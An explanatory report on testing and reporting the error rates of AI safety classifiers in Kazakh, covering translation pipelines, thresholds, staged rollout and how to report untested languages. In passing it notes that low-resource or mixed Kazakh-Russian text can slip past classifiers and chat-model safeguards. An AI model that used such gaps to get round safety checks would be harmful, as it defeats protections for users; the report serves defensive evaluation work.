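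Predicting how a particular model will do in a particular language is harder. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) gave models matched maths problems in 15 languages, including Russian but no Turkic language. Adding language features to their statistical model explained 92% of the variation in average difficulty between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how individual models differed from that pattern. An operator deploying one classifier in Kazakh needs to know about those differences. When the researchers left a language out and predicted each model's score in it, the typical error was 6.0 points, more than the 5-point margin in the Russian comparison. Adding results from ten problem templates in the missing language reduced the error to 4.2 points.

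Zhang and colleagues provide evidence closer to safety classifiers. Their pooled model of chat models' safety ranked a safe response above an unsafe one 94% of the time, and 87.5% of the time for a language left out entirely. This accuracy is enough to suggest which languages to test first, but it does not give the error rate in a new language, and the study covered only chat models.

Pooling helps most when samples are small. In experiments on medical, census and speech data, *SureMap* (2024) improved estimates mainly for groups with few examples, while complete pooling was best only when data were extremely scarce. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) found that several such methods made estimates more accurate, but cautioned that some need more work before anyone relies on their uncertainty estimates. An operator who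 must show that recall is above 85% needs a reliable lower limit as well as a good estimate.

The main danger of pooling is that it pulls the estimate for an unusual language towards the average, which can hide the unusually bad results that a safety test most needs to find. For example, no reasonable average of WildGuard's scores in the other three RabakBench languages would have predicted how badly it performed in Tamil. *Predicting the Performance of Multilingual NLP Models* (2021) reached a similar conclusion with older models. Its predictions were good only for languages that already had some results, and they could not replace test sets.

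Even 50 harmful Kazakh texts can therefore be worth collecting. In the example above, the classifier caught 35 of the 50. If Kazakh really belonged with languages averaging 85%, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. The evaluator should treat the gap as a reason to label more Kazakh texts, and should report the 35 out of 50 next to the pooled 79% so that readers can see the conflict.

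## What can be done where a classifier has not been validated?

Many operators will have Kazakh-speaking users long before anyone has labelled enough Kazakh text to test a classifier properly. The usual suggestion is to translate each Kazakh message into English or Russian and run a classifier that does well in that language. This sometimes works better than classifying the Kazakh directly. But the classifier's English or Russian score does not apply here, because the translator and classifier together form a new system.

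### Translating each message first

*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) describes a system that identifies the language of each message and sends English text straight to a classifier. A second module translates all other messages into English before they reach the classifier. The developers started from a translation model that already covered Kazakh and extended it to 132 languages.

A harmful message gets through if either step fails. Suppose the translator preserves the harmful meaning in 92% of harmful Kazakh messages, and the classifier catches 95% of those. If the system misses all the rest, its recall is

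0.92 × 0.95 = 0.874

or about 87%. An operator who relied on the classifier's own 95% would expect 5 misses in every 100 harmful messages and get about 13.

The loss can be much larger. X-Guard classified English chatbot answers with 97.2% accuracy, but its accuracy averaged 70.4% on translations of such answers into 132 languages. The classifier was the same throughout, so most of the drop must come from translation, either within the system or when the test was prepared. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures.

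Translating into Russian instead might preserve borrowed words and local names better, but the system would then also make the classifier's errors on Russian text. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) tested 15 classifiers on Russian requests. Qwen3Guard (8B) missed 8% of the harmful ones and Llama Guard 3 (8B) missed 43%. If a translator preserved the harmful meaning of 92% of harmful requests, these two classifiers would catch about 85% and 52% of them.

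Translation can also create false alarms. The Kazakh joke *өлтірем сені* becomes "I'll kill you", without the surrounding slang or spelling that might have shown the writer was joking.

Separate scores for the translator and the classifier don't show how well the two work together. The evaluator has to run labelled Kazakh messages through the whole system and check the final verdicts against the labels, including verdicts on messages that the language identifier misrouted. This requires the same labelled Kazakh texts as a test of direct classification, so translation may improve protection but doesn't reduce the testing the operator has to do.

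### Delay, privacy and mixed text

The 15 classifiers that Oblakov and colleagues timed took between 14 and 243 milliseconds to return a typical verdict. Their own classifier, which generates a single token, was the fastest. A translator has to translate the whole message before the classifier can start, so it may well add more delay than the classifier does. Translation also makes it harder to check a chatbot's answer while the chat model is still writing it. Kazakh normally puts the verb, with its negation, at the end of the sentence, so the translator doesn't have the information to distinguish "I will" from "I will not" until then.

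If the operator uses an outside translation service, a second company receives every Kazakh message, including those about illness, abuse or suicide. It would not receive Russian speakers' messages. The operator can avoid sharing messages by running an open translation model on its own servers, though this would cost money and might produce worse translations.

Language models used as translators can refuse to translate harmful text because of their safety training. If the refusal goes to the classifier instead of a translation, the classifier will pass it because the refusal itself is harmless. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), additional training on translation reduced refusals in every language tested. A simpler precaution is to send any refusal for review.

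A language identifier may label mixed Kazakh-Russian text as Russian, and a system set up to translate only Kazakh would then leave it untranslated. In Savelyev's test of 161 mixed messages, FastText, a widely used identifier, recognised only 49%, while the best model he trained for the purpose recognised 95%. Translating every message that is not clearly all Russian would avoid some of these errors.

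The translation itself may then be poor. In *Low-resource Machine Translation for Code-switched Kazakh-Russian Language Pair*, a Kazakh–Russian model scored 36.0 BLEU on formal text but only 12.3 on 618 real social media sentences that mixed the two languages. Informal writing was probably a larger problem than mixing, because the model still scored between 30 and 35 when the researchers replaced about 15% of the words in the formal text with Russian ones. Current translators are better, but an evaluator should test them on real chat, because formal text with a few Russian words inserted is much easier to translate.

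### Does translation beat direct classification?

In *Translate, then Detect*, the broadest comparison, researchers at Meta and two European universities tested toxicity classifiers in 17 languages, not including Kazakh. They measured the area under the ROC curve, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Area under the curve | Existing classifier, original text | Classifier on English translation | Classifier trained on similar data in the language |
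|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 0.85 | – |
| Arabic | 0.92 | 0.89 | – |
| Tamil | 0.42 | 0.44 | – |

Translation beat an existing classifier in 13 of the 16 languages where a comparison was possible. Four of those wins (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu) mean little, because both methods scored below 0.5. In the ten languages where at least one method did better than guessing, translation won in all but Arabic. Against classifiers trained on similar data in the same language, it won in three of seven cases.

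These results are somewhat biased towards translation, because the researchers compared the best-scoring combination of translator and classifier for each language with the best direct classifier, and there were more combinations than direct classifiers to choose from. When they used one fixed classifier for both methods, translation did better in 12 of 16 languages.

The Turkish result looks encouraging for Kazakh, but the benefit of translation grew with the quality of the translator and the amount of web text in the language, and Kazakh has much less web text than Turkish. Even with a good area under the curve, the operator would still have to find a suitable threshold for translated Kazakh.

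X-Guard's results against Llama Guard 3 (8B) are more mixed. It was more accurate in four of seven languages, including Hindi (85.0% against 72.8%), but much less accurate in French (70.4% against 87.2%). X-Guard was the more accurate of the two in English, so the French result is probably due to its translator rather than its classifier, even though French has plenty of data.

### Training on a small native dataset

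Another option is to train a classifier on examples that people wrote in the language. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) did this for Polish in *Bielik Guard*, using 6,885 texts from chatbot prompts and social media. More than 1,500 volunteers rated the texts, giving over 60,000 ratings in total. The researchers trained the classifier on the share of volunteers who saw each kind of harm in a text, so it could learn which cases people disagree about.

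They then ran it and several other classifiers on 3,000 random Polish prompts. Annotators judged each classifier's flags under that classifier's own policy.

| Classifier | Share of prompts flagged | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard (0.1B) | 2.8% | 77.7% | 0.6% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard (0.1B) | 6.9% | 31.6% | 4.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 10.8% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 19.4% | 11.4% | 17.2% |

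Bielik Guard raised far fewer false alarms than the multilingual classifiers, although it is much smaller. HerBERT-PL-Guard is also Polish, but its developers trained it partly on translated data. The classifiers' policies differ, so data quality may not explain the whole gap, and the table does not show how much harmful content each classifier missed.

In an earlier experiment, two versions of Bielik Guard trained on only 2,295 texts caught 81% and 84% of the harms labelled in the other 4,590 texts. Recall fell to 62% and 69% on copies of those texts with changes such as swapped letters and missing accents. A Kazakh classifier would therefore need training examples typed without the Kazakh letters.

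A dataset of this size is feasible for Kazakh. At a minute per text, three people could each label 6,885 texts in about 115 hours. The result might be worse than in Polish, because Wróbel and colleagues started from models already pretrained on a lot of Polish. Some of the Kazakh texts would also have to be kept out of training for testing.

### General models, reviewers and limits on functions

An operator without training data can use a large general model as the classifier by putting the safety policy in its prompt. This is quick to set up, and the policy can cover local rules, such as Kazakhstan's ban on inciting "discord". It does not remove the language gap. DeepSeek-3.1, the best general model in the African-language comparison, still lost about 18 points when the policy and conversation were not in English. In *Translate, then Detect*, translation followed by an ordinary classifier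 was more accurate than a prompted Llama 3.1 (8B) in six of seven low-resource languages. That model is small and old, and today's largest models may do much better in Kazakh, but they are also slower and more expensive to run on every message.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, whose authors work for or advise a company that sells harm-detection software, recommends sending uncertain cases to reviewers who speak the language. Reviewers can correct false alarms and recognise local jokes and insults, but they see only what the classifier sends them, so they can't catch harmful messages it confidently passes. In the earlier example, the classifier with a 5% false positive rate flagged 585 of 10,000 Kazakh messages, which would take one person almost ten hours to review at a minute each. Few chatbot users will wait that long for a reply, so review suits account suspensions and risky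 actions better than ordinary conversation.

Limiting high-risk functions is the only one of these measures that works without recognising harm in Kazakh. The operator could, for example, stop the chatbot from making payments or sending emails without confirmation until there are test results for Kazakh. Applying the limit to everyone is safer than applying it only to messages identified as Kazakh, which people can get round by adding some Russian. A Kazakh-only limit also gives Kazakh speakers a worse service because nobody has done the testing, so the operator should set a deadline for it.

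### Lowering the threshold

Operators are often advised to lower the threshold in an untested language, on the grounds that blocking too much is better than blocking too little. A lower threshold will catch at least as many harmful messages, but without Kazakh data the operator doesn't know how many more it will catch or how many more people it will wrongly block.

The invented classifier in the earlier threshold example had Kazakh scores that were one point too low. Two other invented classifiers have the same Russian scores and the same spread. The operator lowers the Kazakh threshold from 1 to 0.

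| Average Kazakh score (harmful / harmless) | Recall, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / −1 | 50% → 84% | 2% → 16% |
| 3 / 1 | 98% → 99.9% | 50% → 84% |
| 1 / 0.5 | 50% → 84% | 31% → 69% |

The change may be worthwhile for the first classifier. For the second, which already scores Kazakh too high, the change blocks another third of harmless messages and catches almost no additional harmful ones. No threshold will fix the third, because its scores barely separate harmful Kazakh messages from harmless ones.

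Real classifiers vary this much between languages. One toxicity classifier in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* typically gave harmless test sentences a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. A stricter setting can also flag many more harmless sentences. In the same study, the smallest Qwen3Guard flagged 40–50% of harmless sentences that resembled hate speech in ten languages when only "unsafe" verdicts were counted, and 78–85% when "controversial" verdicts were included.

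Detectors of AI-written text show the same problem in Kazakh. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, five detectors trained on English each flagged between 0% and 81.4% of human-written Kazakh passages at their default thresholds. After they were recalibrated on Kazakh text to flag about 1% of human-written passages, none caught more than 1.3% of the AI-written ones.

With labelled data, an operator can at least measure how changing the threshold affects false positives and recall. Wróbel and colleagues adjusted an early version of Bielik Guard that too often flagged text about crime. Its false positive rate on ordinary prompts fell from 1.2% to 0.6%, while its recall on a set consisting mostly of crime-related prompts fell from 70% to 56%. They judged this trade-off worthwhile, but the operator of a service for teenagers might not.

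### A staged release

It is safer to start by running the classifier on Kazakh messages for a few weeks and storing its scores without using them to block anything. The chat model's own refusals and the limits on risky functions stay in place during the trial. Even before anyone labels a message, the trial can reveal a very high false positive rate. If only about 1% of messages are harmful and the classifier flags 40%, nearly all the flags must be false alarms.

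Kazakh speakers then label a random sample of the messages, with names, phone numbers and identity numbers removed. The operator should sample Kazakh, Russian and mixed messages separately. In a service with the same language proportions as Savelyev's collection of comments and reviews, a single random sample of 3,000 messages would include only about 305 in Kazakh and 148 mixed.

The sample has to include messages that the classifier did not flag. Bielik Guard flagged 85 of the 3,000 Polish prompts, and 66 of those flags were correct. Annotators labelled only prompts that at least one classifier had flagged, so Wróbel and colleagues could not calculate recall, as they acknowledge. The same 66 correct flags are compatible with very different results:

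| Harmful prompts among the 2,915 that Bielik Guard passed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 100% |
| 10 | 78% | 87% |
| 66 | 78% | 50% |

Reviewing more flagged messages would make the precision figure more exact but reveal nothing about the harmful messages the classifier misses. User complaints have the same weakness, since people complain when the classifier blocks them but seldom when it lets their own harmful request through.

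The evaluator can label a different share of each group if they scale the results back up. Suppose the classifier flags 5,000 of 100,000 Kazakh messages in the trial.

| | Messages | Labelled | Harmful in sample | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 500 | 90 | 900 |
| Not flagged | 95,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 190 |

Estimated recall is 900 / (900 + 190), or 83%, and the false positive rate is about 4%. The recall estimate is uncertain because it depends on four messages. The 95% interval for the unflagged group runs from about 74 to 490 harmful messages, so recall could be between 65% and 92%. This estimate is good enough to detect a classifier that misses most harm, but a precise figure requires a separate set of harmful texts. Labelling extra messages that scored just below the threshold will find more misses per hour. The sample also needs some very low-scoring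 messages, since a euphemism that the classifier doesn't know may score no higher than a harmless question about the weather.

The operator can now set a Kazakh threshold on some of the labelled messages and check it on the rest, though the result will still be approximate. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* estimates that a threshold set on 391 human-written Kazakh passages to flag 1% of such text would really flag between 0.4% and 2.6%. Text length also matters. One detector trained on Kazakh wrongly flagged 7.6% of full passages at its default threshold, but 24.4% of passages cut to 50 words. A threshold set on articles could therefore be badly wrong for chat messages, many of which are shorter than 50 words.

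If the results meet the minimum the operator set in advance, the operator can begin by blocking only the highest-scoring messages for a small share of users. Those users need a way to appeal in Kazakh. The operator should keep labelling a random sample of unflagged messages every month, because changes in slang or updates to the classifier or translator can alter the error rates without warning.

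## How should results that do not exist for a language be reported?

An operator partway through a staged release has to describe the classifier to users, buyers and perhaps a regulator before the Kazakh results are in. Until then, the entry for Kazakh should be "not tested", with a date, where the error rates will later go. Developers rarely write this. Most publish a list of supported languages and an average score, so readers have to guess how the average applies to any one language.

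### What developers claim about Kazakh

The developers of the classifiers compared earlier make very different claims. The counts for PolyGuard and Llama Guard 3 come from Bansal and Mishra.

| Classifier | Languages claimed | Status of Kazakh |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 119 | Supported, no published score from the developer |
| CREST | 100 | Supported, no published score from the developer |
| PolyGuard | 17 | Not on the list |
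| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | Not on the list |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 2 | Not on the list |

Qwen lists Kazakh among the 119 languages and dialects Qwen3Guard supports, and promises "consistent, high quality safety performance". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* contains no Kazakh score, and Kazakh does not appear to be among the 30 RTP-LX languages that it averages under "Others". De Wynter's project page, *RTP-LX*, listed 27 languages in 2024, and a later copy, Ecosyste.ms' *RTP-LX*, lists 38. Neither includes Kazakh, and Turkish is the only Turkic language on either list.

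It is also unclear whether the classifier was trained on any labelled Kazakh examples. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* names 13 languages in the training data and assigns 5.6% of the 1.19 million examples, or about 67,000, to unnamed others. The team also machine-translated examples into 15 languages that it does not list. The report warns that the streaming version may make more errors in low-resource languages, but Qwen's announcement omits this warning.

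CREST makes a similar claim. Bansal and Mishra include Kazakh in their map of 100 languages, but not among the 13 they trained on or the 11 low-resource ones they tested. Kazakh is also not among the 17 languages with separate scores in their tables. To draw the map, they translated MultiJail's harmful prompts into all 100 languages, so they already had a few hundred in Kazakh. Running CREST on these would have measured only recall on translated text, but it would have given Kazakh speakers a first figure.

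Both totals match the language counts of the base models, XLM-R and Qwen3. "Supports Kazakh" therefore probably means that the base model has seen Kazakh text, which is a much weaker claim than saying the classifier recognises harm in Kazakh.

Shorter lists of supported languages are easier to interpret. Llama Guard 3's eight languages include neither Kazakh nor Russian, so an operator in Kazakhstan who uses it has no assurance from the developer that it works in either. A classifier can still work in languages outside its list, as PolyGuard does to some extent on RTP-LX, but the operator has to test it to find out.

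Oblakov and colleagues claim support for only Russian and English in HiveTraceGuard-Pro, and they describe their evidence in more detail. On ordinary Russian requests, their classifier misses about 5% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags about 2% of the harmless. They state that they did not calibrate the threshold for each language, that three of their four internal test sets influenced development, and that at least 27.1% of another Russian test overlaps the training data. They released the model but not their test sets, so outsiders can run the classifier on their own texts but cannot repeat all the published tests.

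Commercial services are harder to check because customers usually cannot download the model. Qwen says Alibaba Cloud's AI Guardrails service uses Qwen3Guard technology, so a buyer might assume that the claim about 119 languages also covers the service. Outsiders can still test such services by sending them messages. *SITO* (2026) describes a test of one commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian.

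### How an average hides a language

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of 9,000 harmful Russian texts and 60% of 1,000 harmful Kazakh ones. These figures are invented.

| | Harmful texts | Caught | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 9,000 | 8,550 | 450 | 95% |
| Kazakh | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Together | 10,000 | 9,150 | 850 | 91.5% |

Kazakh makes up a tenth of the texts but accounts for almost half of the misses. The combined recall also looks very precise, with a 95% interval of 90.9% to 92.0%, because the sample is large. Even if the classifier caught nothing in Kazakh, its combined recall would be 85.5%.

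An average can also improve while performance in one language gets worse. If an update raised Russian recall to 96% and cut Kazakh recall to 52%, combined recall would rise to 91.6%, although the classifier would miss 80 more Kazakh texts.

Giving each language equal weight helps a little. In this example it lowers the average to 77.5%, which suggests a problem. With many languages, though, one very low score has little effect on the average. Qwen3Guard's average of 83.9 across 30 languages, for example, could include a language with a score of zero if the other 29 averaged 86.8. Nobody has reason to think that it does, but the average alone cannot rule it out.

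*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents a classifier for chatbots' answers. Its F1 averages 83.1 over 17 languages, but it misses 4.6% of harmful answers in English and 22.2% in Hindi. The test uses the same 1,709 conversations in every language, and about 284 of the answers are harmful, so the classifier misses roughly 13 in English and 63 in Hindi. Hindi accounts for about one in six of all the misses, though it is only one of the 17 languages. Readers can see this because the paper also gives results for each language.

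For several multilingual tests, Bansal and Mishra publish only one combined F1 score for all the languages, such as 79.9 for the larger CREST model on RTP-LX. An operator cannot work out from this combined score how the model did on Turkish, the closest language to Kazakh in that test.

An average is sometimes a fair summary of the individual languages. *IndicGuard* (2026) gives full results for 11 languages. On users' prompts, its classifier has an F1 of 89.1 in English and averages 87.9 in the ten Indian languages, with little variation among them. The breakdown is useful here because it shows that no language scores far below the others.

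### The state assistant's missing labels

The published figures for Kazakhstan's public services assistant are a local example of the same problem of reporting by language, although they measure how often the assistant answers questions correctly, not how well a safety classifier performs.

The figures come from a regional webinar that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, held in December 2025. The programme, ITU's *National artificial intelligence platform (NAIP)* (2025), lists speakers from National Information Technologies, a state company. The slides on the platform describe an earlier assistant called eGov AI.

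| Accuracy | Language | Number of questions | Who judged the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48.2%, 71.7% and 75.3% in successive rounds | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| 86% | Not given | Not given | Staff, by hand |
| 84% | Kazakh | 2,475 | Staff, by hand |

Kazakh has the better documented result here. With 2,475 questions, the 95% interval around 84% runs from about 82.5% to 85.4%. We can't calculate an interval for the 86% without knowing how many questions it came from. If there were 100, the interval would be 78% to 91%.

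A reader will probably take 86% as the Russian figure and conclude that the two languages are two points apart. That may be right, but the test of the general version could also have included Kazakh questions. If a share k of its questions were in Kazakh, the rest were in Russian, and the assistant again answered 84% of the Kazakh ones correctly, its accuracy in Russian would be

(86 − 84k) / (1 − k)

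| Share of Kazakh questions in the general test | Accuracy in Russian | Gap between languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 2 points |
| Half | 88% | 4 points |
| Four-fifths | 94% | 10 points |

The two published numbers are therefore compatible with either a small gap or a large one. The slides list equal access to digital services as one aim of the Kazakh version, but these numbers cannot show whether it has met that aim.

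It is also unclear whether the testers used new questions. Astana Hub quotes an official, Dmitry Mun, who put the assistant's accuracy at 75%, again without naming a language. He said that staff at public service centres submitted hundreds of questions a day to find weaknesses, and that developers used these to train the assistant further. If later tests reused any of these questions, the accuracy figures would be too high.

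The newer assistant, eGov GPT, offered 50 services by August 2026 (gov.kz, *Kazakhstan Makes 50 Government Services Available Through eGov GPT*, 2026). Visitors to the new digital service centres can type or speak to it in Kazakh or Russian, and a vice minister has said it also understands mixed phrasing. In an opinion piece in The Astana Times, *Kazakhstan Should Test eGov GPT in Kazakh and Russian Before Taking It Abroad*, Elliott Ahn (2026) proposes a public test of whether it works equally well in both languages.

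Ahn wants native speakers to write the same realistic scenarios in Kazakh and Russian for every service. Several testers would then put each scenario to the assistant, typed and spoken, and follow the request to its outcome. They would record whether the assistant guided the visitor correctly and whether it handed them to a human consultant when it should have. Mixed-language requests would form a separate group.

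This design would avoid the main weaknesses of the eGov AI figures, because the questions would match across languages and every result would be labelled by language. Four scenarios for each of the 50 services would give 200 per language, which is enough for a rough overall comparison, but four are too few to judge any single service. To test a safety classifier in the same way, evaluators would add matched harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful, and record the classifier's verdict separately from the assistant's answer.

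### A table that shows what is missing

The following tables show how an operator could report a classifier's results on users' prompts. All the figures are invented. The operator has decided in advance that the lower end of the recall interval must be at least 85% and the upper end of the false positive interval at most 7%.

| Language | Harmful / harmless texts | Origin of the texts | Labellers | Threshold |
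|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakh | 200 / 1,000 | Harmful texts by 100 native writers; harmless messages from the trial | 3 native speakers | 0.42 |
| Russian | 400 / 2,000 | Harmful texts by 200 writers in Kazakhstan; harmless messages from the trial | 3 native speakers | 0.50 |
| English | None collected | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.50, never checked |
| Mixed Kazakh–Russian | 30 / 100 | Messages from the trial | 3 bilingual speakers | 0.42 |

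| Language | Recall (95% interval) | False positive rate (95% interval) | Version and test date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakh | 86% (81–90%) | 6.0% (4.7–7.6%) | 2.1, October 2026 | Tested, requirement not met |
| Russian | 94% (91–96%) | 4.0% (3.2–5.0%) | 2.1, October 2026 | Validated for this use |
| English | Not tested | Not tested | 2.1, no test | Supported by the developer, not tested |
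| Mixed Kazakh–Russian | 24 of 30 (63–90%) | 8 of 100 (4–15%) | 2.1, October 2026 | Too few items |

The Kazakh row shows why "tested" and "validated" need separate entries. Measured recall is 86%, above the 85% minimum, but true recall could easily be below that. Testing on more texts might settle whether it is. The English row has no numbers, even if the developer has published an excellent English score, because that score would come from different texts and perhaps a different threshold. The operator can mention it in a note.

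A short heading should give the policy, the kind of service and the name of whoever ran the test. Chatbots' answers need their own table.

*SITO* comes close to this format. It reports the number of texts, recall and false positive rate for each language group, with 95% intervals, and identifies the run that produced the figures. The false positive rate was 4.3% on text originally written in Ukrainian and 1.3% on English, but the intervals overlap, so readers can see that chance may explain some of the difference. Identifying the run is useful because recall in individual categories moved by as much as 3.4 points when the same English texts went through the service again.

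### Four reasons for a missing number

A reader who finds no Kazakh recall in a table needs to know why, because the reason determines what to do next.

| Entry | When to use it | What to print beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Not tested | Nobody has run this version on labelled texts in the language | The date and any planned test |
| Too few items | A result exists but is too uncertain for the decision | The counts and the interval |
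| Withheld | A result exists but its owner has not published it | The reason, the publication date and who can see it now |
| Not applicable | The measurement is impossible, or the service does not accept the language | The reason |

Published papers often blur these categories. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, for example, gives no score for either Turkish or Kazakh. The Qwen Team must have calculated a score for each of the 30 languages behind "Others" in order to average them, so Turkish was probably tested, while Kazakh was not included in that test.

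Bansal and Mishra print a dash instead of results for two English-only classifiers on mixed-language prompts. Someone could have run those classifiers on the prompts, so "not tested" would be clearer. The Russian prompt-injection test that Oblakov and colleagues used contains 4,417 attempts to override a chatbot's instructions and no harmless requests. A false positive rate cannot be calculated on that set, so "not applicable" would be correct.

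A blank cell could mean any of the four reasons for a missing result, or that someone forgot to fill it in. A zero is worse because it looks like a measurement, and software will include it in calculations. If recall is 94% in Russian and 86% in Kazakh, entering zero for an untested English row lowers the average from 90% to 60%. In a data file, the value should be null, with the reason in a separate column.

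Some results are real zeros, and their counts and intervals distinguish them from missing results. *SITO* found no false positives in three categories of English text. When estimating precision for those categories, it used the upper end of the interval for the false positive rate instead of assuming the rate was zero.

Copying the Russian figure into the Kazakh row would present the bilingual transfer assumption as a finding. Using an average of other languages has much the same problem, and the average would often be too high for a low-resource language. An operator who has estimated Kazakh recall from related languages can report the estimate and the method in the text, but the recall column should contain only results from Kazakh texts. The column should also exclude results for chat models, such as the Kazakh refusal rate that Zaghouani and colleagues measured for GPT-4o.

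Individual texts can also lack a result, because classifiers that generate their verdict as text sometimes produce something that the operator's software cannot read. Oblakov and colleagues grade each model only on texts with a usable verdict and report how many verdicts are missing. Suppose a classifier returns a usable verdict on 180 of 200 harmful Kazakh texts and catches 171 of them. Its recall is 95% on those 180. If the software lets the other 20 through, the service catches 85.5% of the 200. The table should give the recall that reflects how the service handles unreadable verdicts, along with the number of those verdicts.

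### Wording

Much of the confusion comes from sentences that are nearly true. These examples use the real and invented figures above.

| Misleading | Better |
|---|---|
| "The classifier works in 119 languages." | "The developer lists 119 supported languages and gives separate scores on toxic prompts for ten." |
| "Recall is 91.5% in Kazakh and Russian." | "Recall is 95% in Russian (9,000 texts) and 60% in Kazakh (1,000 texts)." |
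| "We found no safety problems in Kazakh." | "We have not tested the classifier in Kazakh." |
| "The classifier is unsafe in Kazakh." | "We do not know the classifier's error rates in Kazakh." |
| "Kazakh and mixed text performed similarly." | "We tested 30 harmful mixed texts, too few to compare with Kazakh." |
| "No Kazakh results exist." | "We found no Kazakh results in the developer's technical report or announcement as of 5 December 2026." |

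A missing result is not evidence that a classifier fails. A classifier that nobody has tested in Kazakh may work well, and an operator who rejects it for that reason alone might choose a worse one whose average score makes it look better than it is.

The last example is a claim about other people's work. A developer may have run tests privately, or a university may have published results in Kazakh or Russian under an unexpected title. Stating where and when you searched lets others continue the search and makes the claim easy to correct.

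### Would publishing weak results help abusers?

Keeping a classifier's detection rates for each language secret would provide little protection in most cases. It is reasonable to object that someone who reads that a classifier catches 60% of harmful messages in Kazakh and 95% in Russian learns which language to use for a harmful request. But an abuser needs only one message to get through and can try several languages in a few minutes. Researchers have also been publishing evidence since 2023 that requests in low-resource languages can get past chat models' safeguards.

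Operators, by contrast, need hundreds of labelled texts to learn the error rate. Without it, they may rely on a Russian result when launching a service for Kazakh-speaking teenagers. Secrecy therefore hinders operators more than people trying to evade the classifier. This is less clear for a commercial service that watches for repeated attempts and closes suspicious accounts, because trial and error is riskier there.

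The level of detail also matters, because a list of the messages that the classifier missed gives an abuser wording to copy, while a recall figure for Kazakh gives only a general hint. Oblakov and colleagues publish error rates but keep their test sets private, which is a workable compromise. A trusted outsider could rerun the private tests to confirm the figures.

If a test reveals a severe weakness that the developer can fix within weeks, briefly delaying publication of the result is defensible, as it is for security flaws in other software. The developer can mark the result "withheld until 1 March 2027" in the table and give the figure to current operators so that they can limit risky functions. The developer should set the same schedule for every language before seeing any results, because if it withholds only poor ones, readers will soon infer that any withheld result is poor.

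### The cost for small developers

Testing every language on a long list would be expensive. The minimum package of 2,400 texts takes each labeller about 40 hours, so 119 languages with two labellers each would need about 9,500 hours, or more than five years for one person working full time. Few small developers could pay for that, and requiring it might leave only the largest companies offering multilingual classifiers.

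Reporting missing results takes almost no work, since a developer can write "not tested" beside 117 languages in an afternoon. It can also claim fewer languages, as Oblakov and colleagues do. Whoever offers a service to Kazakh speakers can then be responsible for testing in Kazakh, since that operator knows the policy and the users. Several operators could share the labelling, or a ministry or university could maintain a private Kazakh test and run any developer's classifier on it for a fee.

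A harder problem is that developers who report gaps candidly can lose customers. A buyer may prefer a large company's promise of 119 languages to a small company's table full of "not tested", although neither offers evidence for Kazakh. Voluntary reporting will not fix this, but buyers can by putting the same table in every tender and treating an unexplained blank as "not tested".

### What the law requires

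The EU's AI Act contains no general duty to publish a safety classifier's error rates by language. Its accuracy rules apply to high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or in decisions about public benefits. Article 15 requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also cover, "when appropriate", performance for the specific groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. A regulator could treat speakers of one language as such a group, but neither article specifies this. Filtering a chatbot's messages is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, though a filter could be part of a high-risk system.

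The EU's Digital Services Act is more specific. Article 42 requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official language of the member states. The rule covers platforms' moderation of users' content, and neither Kazakh nor Russian is an official EU language. It is still a useful precedent because it requires the language breakdown from the companies best able to afford it.

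The slides from the ITU webinar also summarise Kazakhstan's law on artificial intelligence. They list transparent and explainable decisions, logging of all operations, and risk management that includes testing, stress tests and assessments of quality and bias. The state must also be able to withdraw or suspend a system after violations. The summary does not mention performance by language. A bias assessment could reasonably compare Kazakh and Russian, but a developer could also complete one on Russian text alone.

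The same summary mentions official lists of trusted AI systems. If the ministry required separate Kazakh, Russian and mixed-text results before listing a system, developers would have a commercial reason to produce any that are missing.
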